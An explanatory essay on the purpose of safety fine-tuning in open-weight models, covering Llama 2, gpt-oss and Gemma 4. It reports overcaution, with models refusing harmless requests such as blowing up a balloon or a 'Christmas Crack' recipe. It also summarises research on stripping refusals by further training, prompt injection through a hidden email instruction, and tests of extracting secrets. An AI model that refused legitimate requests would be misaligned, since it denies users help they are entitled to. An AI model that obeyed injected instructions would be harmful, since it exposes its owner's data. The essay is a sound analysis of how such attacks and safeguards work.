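# The Purpose of Safety Fine-Tuning in Open-Weight AI Models

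## What safety fine-tuning changes and what the weight holder controls

Developers of open-weight AI models publish the weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone can download, run and change them. Examples include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Before release, developers usually give the conversational version safety fine-tuning, which is further training that makes it refuse, or handle carefully, requests they judge harmful. Companies that keep a model on their own servers do the same and still control the model afterwards, whereas anyone who downloads an open-weight model controls their copy and can undo the training. People disagree about why developers of open-weight models do safety fine-tuning anyway, and about what it achieves.

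### From weights to a chat model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes weights as the strengths of the connections between the nodes of a neural network. In practice, they are stored as a file. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger of its two open models has about 117 billion parameters and takes up roughly 61 gigabytes. The smaller one runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, which many home computers have. Anyone who runs a downloaded model on hardware they control is a weight holder.

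Training sets the weights in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and has not been trained to chat or refuse requests. Post-training then turns the base model into a chat model, which follows instructions. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole sequence for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a research organisation that also publishes its training data and code. Training the 32-billion-parameter model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 chips. About 47 of those days were spent on the base model, which was first trained on 5.5 trillion tokens, and about nine on post-training. In post-training, the model learned from example answers, then from pairs of better and worse answers, and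 finally by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. The distinction between base and chat models is not strict, since Ettinger and colleagues deliberately mixed some instruction data into a late phase of base training.

Safety fine-tuning can be a very small part of post-training. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained four base models of seven to nine billion parameters, each on 1,024 ordinary pairs of instruction and answer and 256 examples of how to respond to a harmful request. For the two models they report in most detail, the compliance rate, or the share of unsafe test requests that a model carries out, was between 0% and 8% on two standard collections of harmful requests, depending on how the examples were worded. Average failure rates were 15% to 27% on four tougher collections, of the kind researchers use to look for ways around refusals. A few hundred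 examples can therefore change how a model responds to plainly harmful requests, but they do noticeably less for difficult ones.

Safety fine-tuning can also make models refuse harmless requests. Kim and Kim asked one of their models how to blow up a balloon, and it declined for safety reasons. When the training examples opened with a stock apology and then gave a reason, the Llama model answered only 39% and 41% of the requests in two collections of harmless questions that sound dangerous. When Kim and Kim cut the apology and kept the reason, those figures rose to 71% and 60%. Compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on one collection of such requests and rose from 2% to 6% on the other. They conclude that the stock phrase teaches a model to react to alarming words instead of to what the person wants. Better training data can reduce these wrongful refusals, but anyone arguing for safety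 fine-tuning has to weigh the remaining ones against whatever harm it prevents.

A chat model that refuses to explain something may well still have the information. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining and that developers struggle to remove it later. Leaving dangerous material out of the pretraining data is a separate measure, one of several attempts at more robust safeguards. OpenAI did some of this for gpt-oss, alongside refusal training.

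### A refusal is a learned tendency

A language model does not produce text directly. As *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) sets out formally, the model takes the tokens so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token:

P(next token | all tokens so far)

Separate software picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and puts the longer text back into the model. This process, called decoding, repeats until the answer is complete.

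Safety fine-tuning changes the model's token probabilities so that, after a harmful request, tokens that begin a refusal are much more likely than they were in the base model. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) compared safety-tuned Llama and Gemma models with their base versions at each token position in harmful answers, and found that they differed far more over the first few tokens than over later ones. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) describes the first few tokens as a kind of signal that conditions everything the model generates next, so an answer that opens with an apology tends to continue as a refusal.

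Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chat model receives a harmful request and assigns 97% probability to openings that lead to a refusal and 3% to openings that lead to an answer. Software that always follows the likelier course will refuse every time. Software that samples in proportion to the probabilities will answer about three times in a hundred, even though the weights and the request are the same. A compliance rate therefore describes a model together with a decoding rule. Kim and Kim's figures, for example, come from software that always took the most probable next token.

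### Who decides what happens to the 97%

On a hosted service, where a provider runs the model and users reach it through an app or programming interface, the provider chooses the decoding rule. Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar, in *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones* (2023), point out that most chatbots don't let users control how the text is sampled. They add that a provider sees all the traffic and can scan it for attempts to bypass the refusals. It can also filter inputs and outputs, and close the accounts of people who break its rules. The model's own tendency to refuse is then one of several layers of protection, all of which the provider controls.

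On a private machine, the weight holder runs the decoding software. The 97% is still in the file, but the software doesn't have to act on it. Developers can ship filters with the weights, but Casper and colleagues call these trivial for a user to disable. Weight holders can easily avoid or remove a model's refusals. Bengio and colleagues find safeguards much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes the removal as quick and cheap.

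People who hold a model's weights can undo its safety fine-tuning, but Bengio and colleagues write that many users will have neither the skill nor the incentive to do so, and that they are concerned about highly motivated malicious actors. Much of the disagreement over safety fine-tuning is about how many people are in each group and how much harm each group would do.

A developer also cannot undo an open-weight release the way it can roll back a hosted model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which ran on its own servers, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version. Casper and colleagues compare this case with gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released that August and which had more than three million downloads a month when they wrote. If a similar fault had been found in that model, OpenAI could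 not have reversed the release, because each copy is stored on someone else's disk and works without any connection to OpenAI. OpenAI could have published a corrected version, but weight holders would have decided whether to download it.

Developers and hosting platforms keep some influence. A platform can make a model harder to find by taking it down. Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, though a determined person can still look for a copy stored or posted elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute notes that halting downloads can slow a model's spread, and that a developer can speed its decline by releasing a safer replacement.

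The lack of a central operator also makes the subject hard to study. The provider of a hosted service has records of what people ask and how often the model refuses, but no one has such records for open-weight models as a whole. Casper and colleagues list the difficulty of tracking these models' spread, use and impact among the main obstacles to managing their risks. This difficulty is a large part of why there is less evidence on what safety fine-tuning achieves in the world than on what it does to test scores.

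### Why developers do it, and what it achieves

In its model card for gpt-oss, OpenAI warns that determined attackers could remove the models' refusals through further training after release, and that OpenAI would then be unable to add protections or revoke access. OpenAI also reports that it trained the models to follow its safety policies "by default", and that this training worked. On a standard test, the larger model avoided disallowed content in 97% to 100% of cases, depending on the category. On a harder set of longer, more realistic conversations, the range was 69% to 97%.

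OpenAI also did not rely on those refusals when it assessed the gravest risks. It trained versions of the larger model to stop refusing, gave them extra training in biology or hacking, and kept them private. It concluded that even these versions fell short of the capability level it treats as high-risk. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) states that the findings informed the decision to release. If these risks were acceptable without the refusals, the refusals must have had some other purpose.

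Researchers and developers have offered four main reasons for the practice:

- It protects casual users, people who take a model as it comes and will not spend effort changing it, from harmful output.
- It adds friction, the time, skill, money or lost quality that stands between a person and a harmful use.
- It sets norms, so that other developers and the platforms that host models come to treat refusals as a standard part of a responsible release.
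- It limits legal liability, by letting a developer show that it took precautions and that any harm followed from someone else's decision to remove them.

Sceptics argue that safety fine-tuning achieves little against anyone who means harm, and that the effort belongs elsewhere. This view is compatible with seeing some value in the training. Narayanan and colleagues write that model alignment, their broader term for such training, protects everyday users and makes misuse harder for casual wrongdoers. In the same essay, they call it pointless against adversaries who can write code or have even a small budget. *AI safety is not a model property* also argues for defences well beyond the model, while accepting that aligning models is not useless.

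Each of the four reasons can be a motive for safety fine-tuning, an effect of it, or both, and motive and effect need separate evidence. In its announcement, OpenAI called safety "of particular importance for open models" and presented the release as a step towards new safety standards for the field. Such statements are only modest evidence of motive, since a company has every incentive to describe its products as safe, and they cannot show whether any other developer changed its practice. Effects can also differ from motives. A developer that cares only about lawsuits may still spare a teenager a harmful answer, and one that wants to protect the public may train refusals into a model that hardly anyone uses in its original form.

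### What would count as evidence

An observation tests a claim only if it would have come out differently had the claim been false. Refusal scores at release therefore don't test most of the claims above. OpenAI would have recorded the same 97% to 100% whether later users all kept the refusals or all removed them. The share of real use that runs on unmodified models is a better test of the claim about casual users, because that share should be large if the claim is true. Sceptics tend to cite the ease of removal first, which shows that the barrier is low, but only observations of people can show whether a low barrier turns anyone away.

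It matters, too, what the comparison is. A developer with a finished model can release it with safety training, release it without, or keep it back. Write H(with), H(without) and H(none) for the harm that would follow in each case. Then:

- harm prevented by safety fine-tuning = H(without) − H(with)
- harm added by the release = H(with) − H(none)

If H(none) is 100 in arbitrary units, H(without) is 110 and H(with) is 107, safety fine-tuning prevents 3 units of harm and the release still adds 7. Someone who defends the training and someone who opposes the release can both be right about this model, but they will misunderstand each other if neither says which difference they mean. The harm added by the release is close to what Bengio and colleagues call marginal risk, the extra risk a release creates beyond the risk from existing models and other technologies. They caution that small increases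 can add up over many releases.

H(none) is above zero because other models are already available. When OpenAI compared gpt-oss-120b with existing open models on biological risk, it found at least one that scored at or near the same level on most of its tests. Where that is so, all three quantities may be close together for that danger, and refusals in one more model will make little difference to it. H(without) has real examples, since Ettinger and colleagues publish their base models alongside the chat versions. But no one can observe the same model under all three conditions, so researchers must compare different models or run experiments that imitate part of the choice.

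H(with) is the easiest of the three to get wrong. It has to include the harm people do with both the model as its developer released it and modified copies, which are versions republished with the safety training deliberately removed. A developer who tests only the original file will underestimate H(with) and therefore overestimate how much harm safety fine-tuning prevents.

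## The view that it protects people who use the model as released

One defence of safety fine-tuning is that it protects people who use a chat model as released, whether they download it or open an app that runs on it, from output they do not want. On this view, the ease of removing the training is no objection, because the developer did not intend it for people who would remove it.

### The case from accidental harm

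Narayanan and colleagues made this case in 2023. GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, could already write a homework essay, but until 2021 nobody would have considered releasing such a model to the general public. It repeated offensive stereotypes from its training data even when users hadn't asked for them, and an opening like "Two Muslims walked into a" was enough to trigger them. Meta withdrew Galactica, a language model for science, within days of its release because it tended to produce biased nonsense. ChatGPT came out a couple of weeks after Galactica and became a huge business. Narayanan and colleagues attribute much of its success to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to train it further.

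They argue that people can still get harmful text out of a trained chatbot, but only if they set out to do it. Someone who wants help with a cover letter won't get harmful text by accident, so the training works for that person. The essay concedes that it does not stop capable adversaries, from governments that can train their own models to scammers who can pay someone to strip the refusals from an open one. Showing that an expert can remove the refusals is therefore not evidence about whether they help ordinary users.

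The historical comparison is suggestive but loose. OpenAI changed much more than safety behaviour between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. ChatGPT also followed instructions and held a conversation, so we can't tell from its success how much the safety changes contributed. Narayanan and colleagues note that companies have released aligned chatbots that did harm anyway, and that training can't fix a product whose whole concept is creepy. They also doubt that a purely technical solution will be enough for agents that act on their own.

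A larger difficulty is that the essay's examples are mostly hosted products. The essay compares model alignment to content moderation on social media, where a single failure usually does little damage. The company hosting a model can also step in when the model fails, but a person who runs a model on a laptop has no such company to rely on. Safety training matters more to that person because there may be no other safeguard, but its failures also go unnoticed and uncorrected. According to the essay, regular people use products and lack the time or expertise to install and modify an open model. If that is right, most of the everyday users whom an open-weight model's refusals protect are using it through an app, and the business that built the app holds the weights.

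### When the weight holder wants the refusals

Many people who hold a model's weights want to keep its safeguards, though people discussing open weights often assume they want to get round them. A company that builds a customer-service app on an open-weight model chooses the decoding software and could undo the safety training. It has no reason to, because it would lose customers if the app insulted them or encouraged self-harm. The company's control of decoding therefore doesn't threaten the refusals. Anyone who does want to get round them is a user of the app, who can type messages but has no direct access to the model.

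OpenAI trained gpt-oss with this arrangement in mind. In the model card, OpenAI distinguishes the provider that runs the model, the developer who builds an app on it and the end user. It trained the models to follow an order of authority when instructions conflict. System-level instructions override the developer's, and the developer's override the user's. Text returned by a tool, such as the contents of a web page, ranks last. OpenAI's stated aim is to let providers and developers each control guardrails at their own level.

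The gpt-oss models are only moderately good at following a developer's instructions when a user tries to override them. In one set of tests, OpenAI instructed the models to keep a password or a certain phrase secret, and then a user message tried to trick them into revealing it. Both gpt-oss models generally did worse than o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model, and OpenAI writes that it needs more research to understand why. It concludes that developers may be less able to block attacks on gpt-oss through written instructions than OpenAI is with o4-mini. On a separate test of known tricks for getting round refusals, the open and closed models performed about equally. OpenAI also points out that developers can train gpt-oss further to resist the attacks they meet, which relies on the same access to the weights that lets others remove the refusals.

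Safety fine-tuning can also protect the person who holds the weights. Suppose someone runs an open-weight model at home to sort her email, and a stranger sends her a message with a hidden instruction to forward her bank statements. A model that ignores the instruction protects her, and the sender cannot undo its training, because the sender controls only the text of the message, not the weights or the decoding. Researchers call this attack prompt injection, and OpenAI trained gpt-oss to resist it. Calling this safety fine-tuning stretches the term a little, since the model is refusing an instruction in a document rather than a request from its user.

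However, the email case supports this view less than it seems to. Narayanan and colleagues discuss nearly the same example, a chatbot with access to a person's Gmail, and call it "extremely dubious" to treat model alignment as the main defence. One successful attack can expose private data permanently, so a safeguard that usually works is not enough. The scores of gpt-oss on conflicting instructions also suggest that the training is not reliable enough to be the main defence. The training is still worth having for the owner of the inbox, but she would be unwise to rely on it and let the assistant send messages unchecked.

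Businesses do build on open weights. People's Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026), an article on the spread of Chinese open-weight models, describes how BOE, a display manufacturer, built an industrial model on a Chinese open one and uses it in its factories. A group in Singapore built Sea-Lion v4, a model for Southeast Asian languages, on Alibaba's Qwen. These cases do not show how much the builders valued refusals, which are quite useful in a general assistant for the public but of little use in a system that finds and repairs faults on a production line.

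In both examples, it is also unclear what "as released" covers. BOE combined its base model with its own factory data, so its staff do not use the model that the original developer tested. A builder who trains a model further has to check its safety behaviour again. OpenAI warns that some developers and enterprises will need extra safeguards to match the protections around its hosted models. It also put no direct training pressure on the written reasoning that gpt-oss produces before its answer, and it tells developers to filter that text before showing it to users. Someone who runs the model at home and reads the reasoning may therefore see material that the final answer would have left out.

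### The same weights in the developer's own service

A developer may also have its own customers to protect. Moonshot AI, a start-up in Beijing, published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. According to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), the company also sells access to K3 through a programming interface, at a third of the price of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. People's Daily describes this as a general pattern, in which companies that publish their weights still earn money by running models in the cloud, operating agent platforms and fine-tuning models for clients.

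A company that also hosts its model needs it to behave acceptably for the people who use the service. Once the company has trained the model to do that, publishing the same file is easier than preparing a second version without refusals. The refusals in the downloaded copy would then be a by-product of the hosted business. They could still protect people who download the model, but the developer may not have had those people in mind.

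Neither article discusses safety training, so they show only that the incentive exists. The incentive also cannot explain every case. Google keeps its Gemini models proprietary and publishes Gemma as a separate open family, yet it still gave Gemma its own safety training. What developers chose to release and what they tested beforehand are better evidence of their intent.

### What Meta released with Llama 2

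Meta's decisions in 2023 are a useful test because the company published some models with safety training and some without. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes models in four sizes, from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, each with a base version and a chat version. Only the chat versions had safety fine-tuning. Meta released both versions of three sizes and held back both versions of the 34-billion-parameter model.

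The gap between the two kinds of model was wide on ToxiGen, a test of toxic language about minority groups. These are the percentages of toxic outputs that Touvron and colleagues report:

| Model size (parameters) | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 21.25% | 0.00% |
| 13 billion | 26.10% | 0.00% |
| 34 billion | 21.19% | 0.02% |
| 70 billion | 24.60% | 0.01% |

These figures fit the view that the training protects ordinary users, since they concern the kind of output that made GPT-3 unfit for the public. But they overstate the effect of safety fine-tuning alone, because a chat model differs from its base model in all of its post-training, including the part that only teaches it to answer questions. Two rival 7-billion-parameter models show how much the rest of post-training could contribute. Falcon's base model produced toxic text 14.53% of the time and its instruction-following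 version 7.89%, while MPT's rate was 22.32% for the base model and 16.33% for the instruction-following version.

Another Meta experiment came closer to isolating the effect of safety training than a comparison of base and chat models can, because it varied only the amount of safety data. Touvron and colleagues trained six versions on the same set of about 900,000 ordinary examples, adding anywhere from none to about 100,000 safety examples. As the safety data increased, the worst answers to risky prompts became much rarer, and average helpfulness stayed the same. The scores came from Meta's own automated graders, which measure the quality of answers and not harm to anyone.

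By Meta's count, the model wrongly refused only about 0.05% of normal requests, even after training on all the safety data. It wrongly refused a much larger share of 210 harmless questions that Meta had written to look dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet. Touvron and colleagues admit that their safety tuning "goes too far" in some instances.

Meta's instructions to its annotators also suggest that it wanted to protect users. Besides crime and hate, the risk categories included self-harm, eating disorders and unqualified medical, financial or legal advice, where the likely victim is the person asking. A good answer was supposed to address any immediate danger first, then explain the risks to the user, and then offer further information if possible. That guidance is better suited to helping someone who may need it than to stopping a determined attacker.

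### The argument over Meta's motives

In October 2023, Gade, Ladish and Lermen reported in *unRLHF* that they could cheaply undo the safety fine-tuning of openly released models, and they presented the result as a case against publishing weights. A commenter on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post, argued that this criticism was misplaced because Meta had designed the safeguard for people who use the model unmodified, and the paper showed it failing against people who modify the model.

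The commenter noted that Meta had published base models with no refusals in them, and could find no test by Meta of whether people could remove the guardrails from the chat models. The commenter reasoned that a company relying on refusals to restrain technically skilled users would be unlikely to publish such base models and would have tested the guardrails. Both choices make sense if Meta wanted to give everyday users a model that was safe to chat with from the start and leave technical users free to change it.

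Gade replied that the main point was that the safety training can be removed cheaply, and that Meta and the wider community should make deliberate choices with this in mind. Gade also thought the paper showed real concern about safety, since it described the training at length and Meta had withheld the 34-billion-parameter model when it could not get it to meet the company's standards. The commenter agreed that this was why Meta withheld the model, but took the standard to be whether it would chat safely as released. Gade accepted the distinction between the two aims and said the post was partly meant to draw attention to it, especially for readers without a technical background.

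In a footnote, Touvron and colleagues give a different reason for the delay, "a lack of time to sufficiently red team". Red teaming means having people try to provoke harmful output before release, and Meta used more than 350 people for it across the project. A lack of time doesn't imply that the model failed the testing, and the published results don't reveal a failure either. The 34-billion-parameter chat model produced toxic text in 0.02% of cases on ToxiGen, and Touvron and colleagues describe the rate of safety violations as low across all model sizes.

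Both sides therefore relied on a claim that the paper does not support. The correction weakens the commenter's case slightly more than Gade's, because Meta also held back the 34-billion-parameter base model. If Meta had worried only about how the chat model behaves as released, it could have published that base model alongside the other three. But it may have wanted to release each pair together. Meta's red teaming also tested whether the models could help produce weapons, and those results matter for a base model too.

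The rest of the commenter's argument holds. Meta acted as though it expected skilled users to look after their own safety. It knowingly released three base models that produced toxic text more than a fifth of the time on ToxiGen. Touvron and colleagues told users of those models to be "particularly cautious" and to take extra steps before deploying them. They said they had avoided filtering the training data aggressively, partly to make the base models more useful for tasks such as detecting hate speech.

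Meta also offered misuse as a reason for the tuning. In the same paper, Touvron and colleagues acknowledge that not everyone who uses AI models has good intentions, mention bioterrorism and cybercrime, and write that they tuned the models to avoid these topics and to reduce any help they might give. But Meta's release of the base models suggests that it did not expect the refusals to stop anyone competent.

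### How OpenAI decided to release gpt-oss

Two years later, OpenAI judged the gravest risks of gpt-oss by testing private versions that no longer refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Earlier open-weight developers had estimated harm by measuring how often a model refused such requests. The key flaw they see is that this tests only the released version, while a determined attacker would use another.

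OpenAI assumed a strong attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of roughly seven figures in US dollars. The attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could do extensive further training on it. OpenAI then took the role of this attacker, using its own best methods.

Wallace and colleagues compared the modified gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already placed below its "High" level of dangerous capability. In biology, a model at that level can meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. The modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse on the others. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risk, it performed about as well as o3 on average. It scored below o3 on every hacking test. Every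 model, including o3, scored zero on the simulated networks unless it received hints.

The comparison with other open models was closer. Wallace and colleagues tested DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and found that the modified gpt-oss was generally the most capable in biology, though often by a margin small enough to be noise. On SecureBio's tests, it scored about three to five points higher than the DeepSeek model. They did not give the other models the same extra training, so the comparison probably understates what an attacker could get from those models and overstates the added risk of releasing gpt-oss. They concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capability already available.

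Refusals had little effect on most of these measurements. The released gpt-oss never refused a hacking task, and only one of OpenAI's own biology tests drew many refusals. The released model scored zero on that test because it refused to answer, while the modified version did better than the human experts. Anyone who looked only at the released model's score would have mistaken its refusals for a lack of knowledge.

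OpenAI also asked outside reviewers SecureBio, the evaluation group METR and the researcher Daniel Kang to check the method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked as most urgent. Wallace and colleagues list remaining weaknesses: their training data was fairly small and its coverage incomplete, some results were noisy, and better tools might have drawn more capability out of the model.

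OpenAI's conduct partly fits the view that refusals are for people who use the model as released. The assessment covered two kinds of severe harm but left out fraud, harassment and other common misuse, so it cannot show that OpenAI expected refusals to do nothing about those. OpenAI also trained the models to resist known tricks for getting around refusals. App builders would want that protection against customers who try these tricks, but a company trying to discourage misuse in general would do the same training.

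The assessment's result may also not hold for later models. Wallace and colleagues warn that even small open models may reach the High level if progress continues, and that safe releases will then probably need new approaches, such as ways to stop people training a model towards certain tasks. Xinhua reports that by July 2026 Kimi K3 ranked third among all models on the general index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. OpenAI could release gpt-oss because the model's risks seemed tolerable even without its refusals. If a model would be too dangerous without its refusals, its developer cannot defend the release by pointing to its default behavior.

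### What Google writes about Gemma 4

Developers document what they did better than why they did it. Casper and colleagues reviewed the technical reports and model cards of widely used open-weight models to see which safety techniques developers report, but the same techniques can be used for different reasons. Google's documents for Gemma 4, an open-weight model family from 2026, do include some reasons.

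Google's Gemma team writes in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) that its safety policies aim to prevent the models from producing harmful content. It lists child sexual abuse material, dangerous content such as the promotion of suicide, sexually explicit content, hate speech and harassment. The list includes both harm to users and harm that users might do to others. The team also writes that it must keep weighing the benefits of openness against the risk of malicious use. Its stated reasons, like Meta's, therefore cover both accidents and misuse.

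Google's choices lean more towards protecting people who use the model as released. The team tested Gemma 4 without safety filters, which is how downloaders receive it. It reports minimal policy violations, large improvements over Gemma 3 and few unjustified refusals. The safety section includes no tests of modified copies. Like Meta, Google also published the base models, according to *Gemma 4 31B*, Google DeepMind's model card for the largest of them. Google encourages developers to add content safeguards suited to their own products, and the Gemma team calls for a "system-level approach". These choices assume that whoever holds the weights is building an application and wants it to behave well.

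An independent test partly supports the claimed improvement. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) describes an automated search for prompts that draw unsafe output from successive Gemma models. The prompts succeeded 19.0% of the time against Gemma 2, 33.7% against Gemma 3 and 12.3% against Gemma 4. Google therefore compared Gemma 4 with an unusually weak predecessor, though Gemma 4 also resisted the prompts better than Gemma 2 did. With only three runs, the difference between Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 was not statistically significant, but Gemma 3 did worse in all three.

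Gemma 4's protection was also uneven. The success rate was at or near zero in four categories of harm, but prompts aimed at misinformation succeeded 52.8% of the time. That figure matters to a business whose customers may try to make the model misbehave. It is weaker evidence about accidental harm, because the search was trying to make the model fail and most chatbot users aren't. A test of accidental harm would use ordinary requests and count how often the model produced harmful content the user hadn't asked for.

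### What the view predicts

As a claim about motive, the view predicts that developers will test the model they release, keep wrongful refusals low and feel free to publish base models. Meta and Google did all three. As a claim about effect, it needs two further things to be true. Most use of open-weight models should run on models as released, and people who use models that way should come to more harm when the models lack safety training. A simple formula shows how the two combine:

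accidental harm prevented = N × s × (p₀ − p₁)

Here N is the number of conversations people have with a model and its copies, and s is the share that run on the model as released. The rate of accidental harm per conversation is p₀ without safety fine-tuning and p₁ with it. As an invented example, suppose people have a million conversations, 80% of them run on the released model, and fine-tuning cuts accidental harm from five cases per 10,000 conversations to one. Fine-tuning then prevents 320 cases. If only 10% of the conversations ran on the released model, it would prevent 40. A full account would also subtract the harm from wrongful refusals, such as when a worried person asks about a medicine and gets no answer.

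Data on downloads and use can help estimate the share of people who use the model as released (s). It is harder to measure how much safety fine-tuning reduces their risk of harm (p₀ − p₁). Meta's ToxiGen percentages don't measure this, because the test raises sensitive subjects far more often than ordinary people do, and because toxic output doesn't always injure someone. The best evidence would come from tracking what happens to similar people who use two chat models that differ only in their safety training. If the two groups fared about the same, or if nearly everyone used modified copies, safety fine-tuning would be protecting very few people from accidents, whatever its developers intended.

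## The view that it adds friction to misuse

Refusals may also affect people who want harmful output but won't go to much trouble to get around them. On this view, even a weak barrier stops someone who is acting on impulse, lacks technical skill or is only mildly motivated.

### The case for a weak barrier

Narayanan and colleagues have in mind everyday users who occasionally do harmful things, such as a teenager who bullies someone by generating dozens of messages that seem to come from different people. They write that model alignment "raises the bar for the adversary" in such cases and strengthens the other defences.

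*Self-Destructing Models* (2022) gives an early technical version of the argument. It proposes training public models to resist adaptation to a chosen harmful task, so that a misuser would need more computing power, data and talent. It offers this as a supplement to licences and access controls, since no single strategy can prevent harmful uses.

The teenager in the example uses a commercial chatbot with a provider behind it. No provider backs up a refusal on a home computer, and anyone who has installed a model at home has already shown more patience than the average chatbot user. The argument is therefore weaker for home users than for customers of an app that a business has built on an open-weight model.

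### Effort limits

Suppose each would-be misuser has a limit L, the most effort they will spend on getting round a refusal. They can remove the safety training themselves, at cost R, or find and run a modified copy, at cost C. Either way the result may be a worse model, and Q is that loss of quality, expressed as the extra effort needed to make up for it. If Q is the same for both routes, then:

barrier = min(R, C) + Q

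The barrier stops everyone whose L is below it.

Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a model. Of these, 600 would give up after ten minutes, 300 would give up after a day, and 100 would never give up. If removing the safety training takes half a day and no modified copy exists, the training stops 600 people. If someone then publishes a modified copy that takes thirty minutes to find and run, the barrier is much lower but still stops the same 600, whereas a copy that takes five minutes would leave nobody stopped.

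Raising or lowering the barrier changes the number of people stopped only if the change crosses someone's limit. Evidence that an expert can remove safety training cheaply is evidence about R, but not about C or L. The quality of a modified copy's answers can matter as much as access to the copy. If the five-minute copy's answers were so poor that users needed another 20 minutes to correct them, the barrier would be 25 minutes and would again stop 600 people.

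A barrier that stops 600 of 1,000 people may prevent much less than 60% of the harm. Suppose those 600 would each do one unit of harm, while 300 of the others would each do two and the remaining 100 would each do thirty. The barrier would then prevent 600 of 4,200 units, or about 14%. Even that assumes that the people it stops give up, when some may get the same help from another model or a search engine.

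Bengio and colleagues say a key gap in the evidence is how well technical measures against misuse of open-weight models work in practice. Researchers in other fields have measured how small barriers affect behaviour, and three cases are especially similar to safety fine-tuning.

### Smaller packs of paracetamol

In September 1998, the UK limited packs of paracetamol, a common painkiller that can be fatal in overdose, to 32 tablets in pharmacies and 16 in other shops. People could still buy the drug without a prescription. The UK introduced the limits partly because many people treated for overdoses had told interviewers that they acted on impulse and used what was already in the house.

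In *Long term effect of reduced pack sizes of paracetamol on poisoning deaths*, Hawton, Bergen and colleagues (2013) compared deaths in England and Wales up to the end of 2009 with a projection of the earlier trend. They estimated 17 fewer deaths per quarter than expected, a reduction of 43%, or about 765 fewer deaths over eleven and a quarter years. When they assumed that deaths would otherwise have levelled off instead of continuing to rise, the estimated reduction was 35%.

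Whether the rules caused the fall is disputed. *Interrupted Time-Series Analysis of Regulations to Reduce Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Poisoning* (Morgan, Griffiths and Majeed, 2007) also found a sudden drop, of 2.69 deaths per million people, but deaths involving aspirin and antidepressants fell similarly. Antidepressants are the better comparison because they were prescription-only and the rules did not apply to them, whereas the rules did cover aspirin. Morgan and colleagues concluded that there was little evidence that the rules had done more than coincide with a wider decline. A commentary, *Does Restricting Pack Size of Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Reduce Suicides?* (Buckley and Gunnell, 2007), said this conclusion might puzzle readers, given that average deaths had fallen from 212 a year to 154.

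Hawton and colleagues later adjusted for deaths from other drugs and for suicides overall, and their estimate barely changed. But the sudden drop disappeared when they dated the change to January 1998, when smaller packs began to appear. Studies in Scotland had also found no effect on deaths. *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, an overview of systematic reviews, describes the early evidence on deaths as mixed and later studies as more favourable. The rules probably saved lives, but how many is uncertain.

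There is little sign that people switched to other methods. According to *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates*, paracetamol suicides in England and Wales fell from 149 in 1997 to 69 in 2009, while all suicides fell from 4,830 to 4,682. Suicides by other methods therefore fell slightly, from 4,681 to 4,613, whereas switching would have increased them.

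A limit that any determined person could overcome still seems to have changed what happened to impulsive people. It may have made their overdoses less dangerous, since Hawton and colleagues note that hospitals in England saw no fall in non-fatal paracetamol overdoses. A refusal might similarly leave someone with a cruder scam or a less convincing threat, and that benefit would not appear in a count of attempts.

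The comparison fails in two ways. A suicidal crisis can pass while the means are out of reach, but someone planning a fraud may be just as willing to commit it the next day. Tablets also run out, so the limit applies again at each purchase, whereas a modified copy of a model stays on the disk and its owner faces no barrier the next time they want to misuse it.

### Warnings to people seeking illegal sexual material

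A refusal reaches people at the moment they ask for something harmful. Online warnings also reach people as they are about to act, and researchers have tested them in randomised trials. *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* (Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial that used a real-looking fitness website aimed at young Australian men. The site carried a fake advertisement offering free pornography to anyone who uploaded a sexual image of a woman. The researchers randomly assigned the 528 people who clicked on it to see no warning, a written warning or the same warning with an animation. The text stated that sharing sexual images of people who look under 18 is a crime.

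Sixty percent of those who saw no warning tried to enter the advertised site, compared with 43% of those who saw the written warning and 38% of those who saw the animated one. The difference between the two warnings could be due to chance. An earlier trial by much the same team used an advertisement for "barely legal" pornography, a lawful stand-in for illegal material. In that trial, 73% of people who saw no warning tried to enter, compared with about half of those who saw a warning about police monitoring or the law. CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice service that rates crime-prevention programmes, rates such warnings "Effective" based on the two trials.

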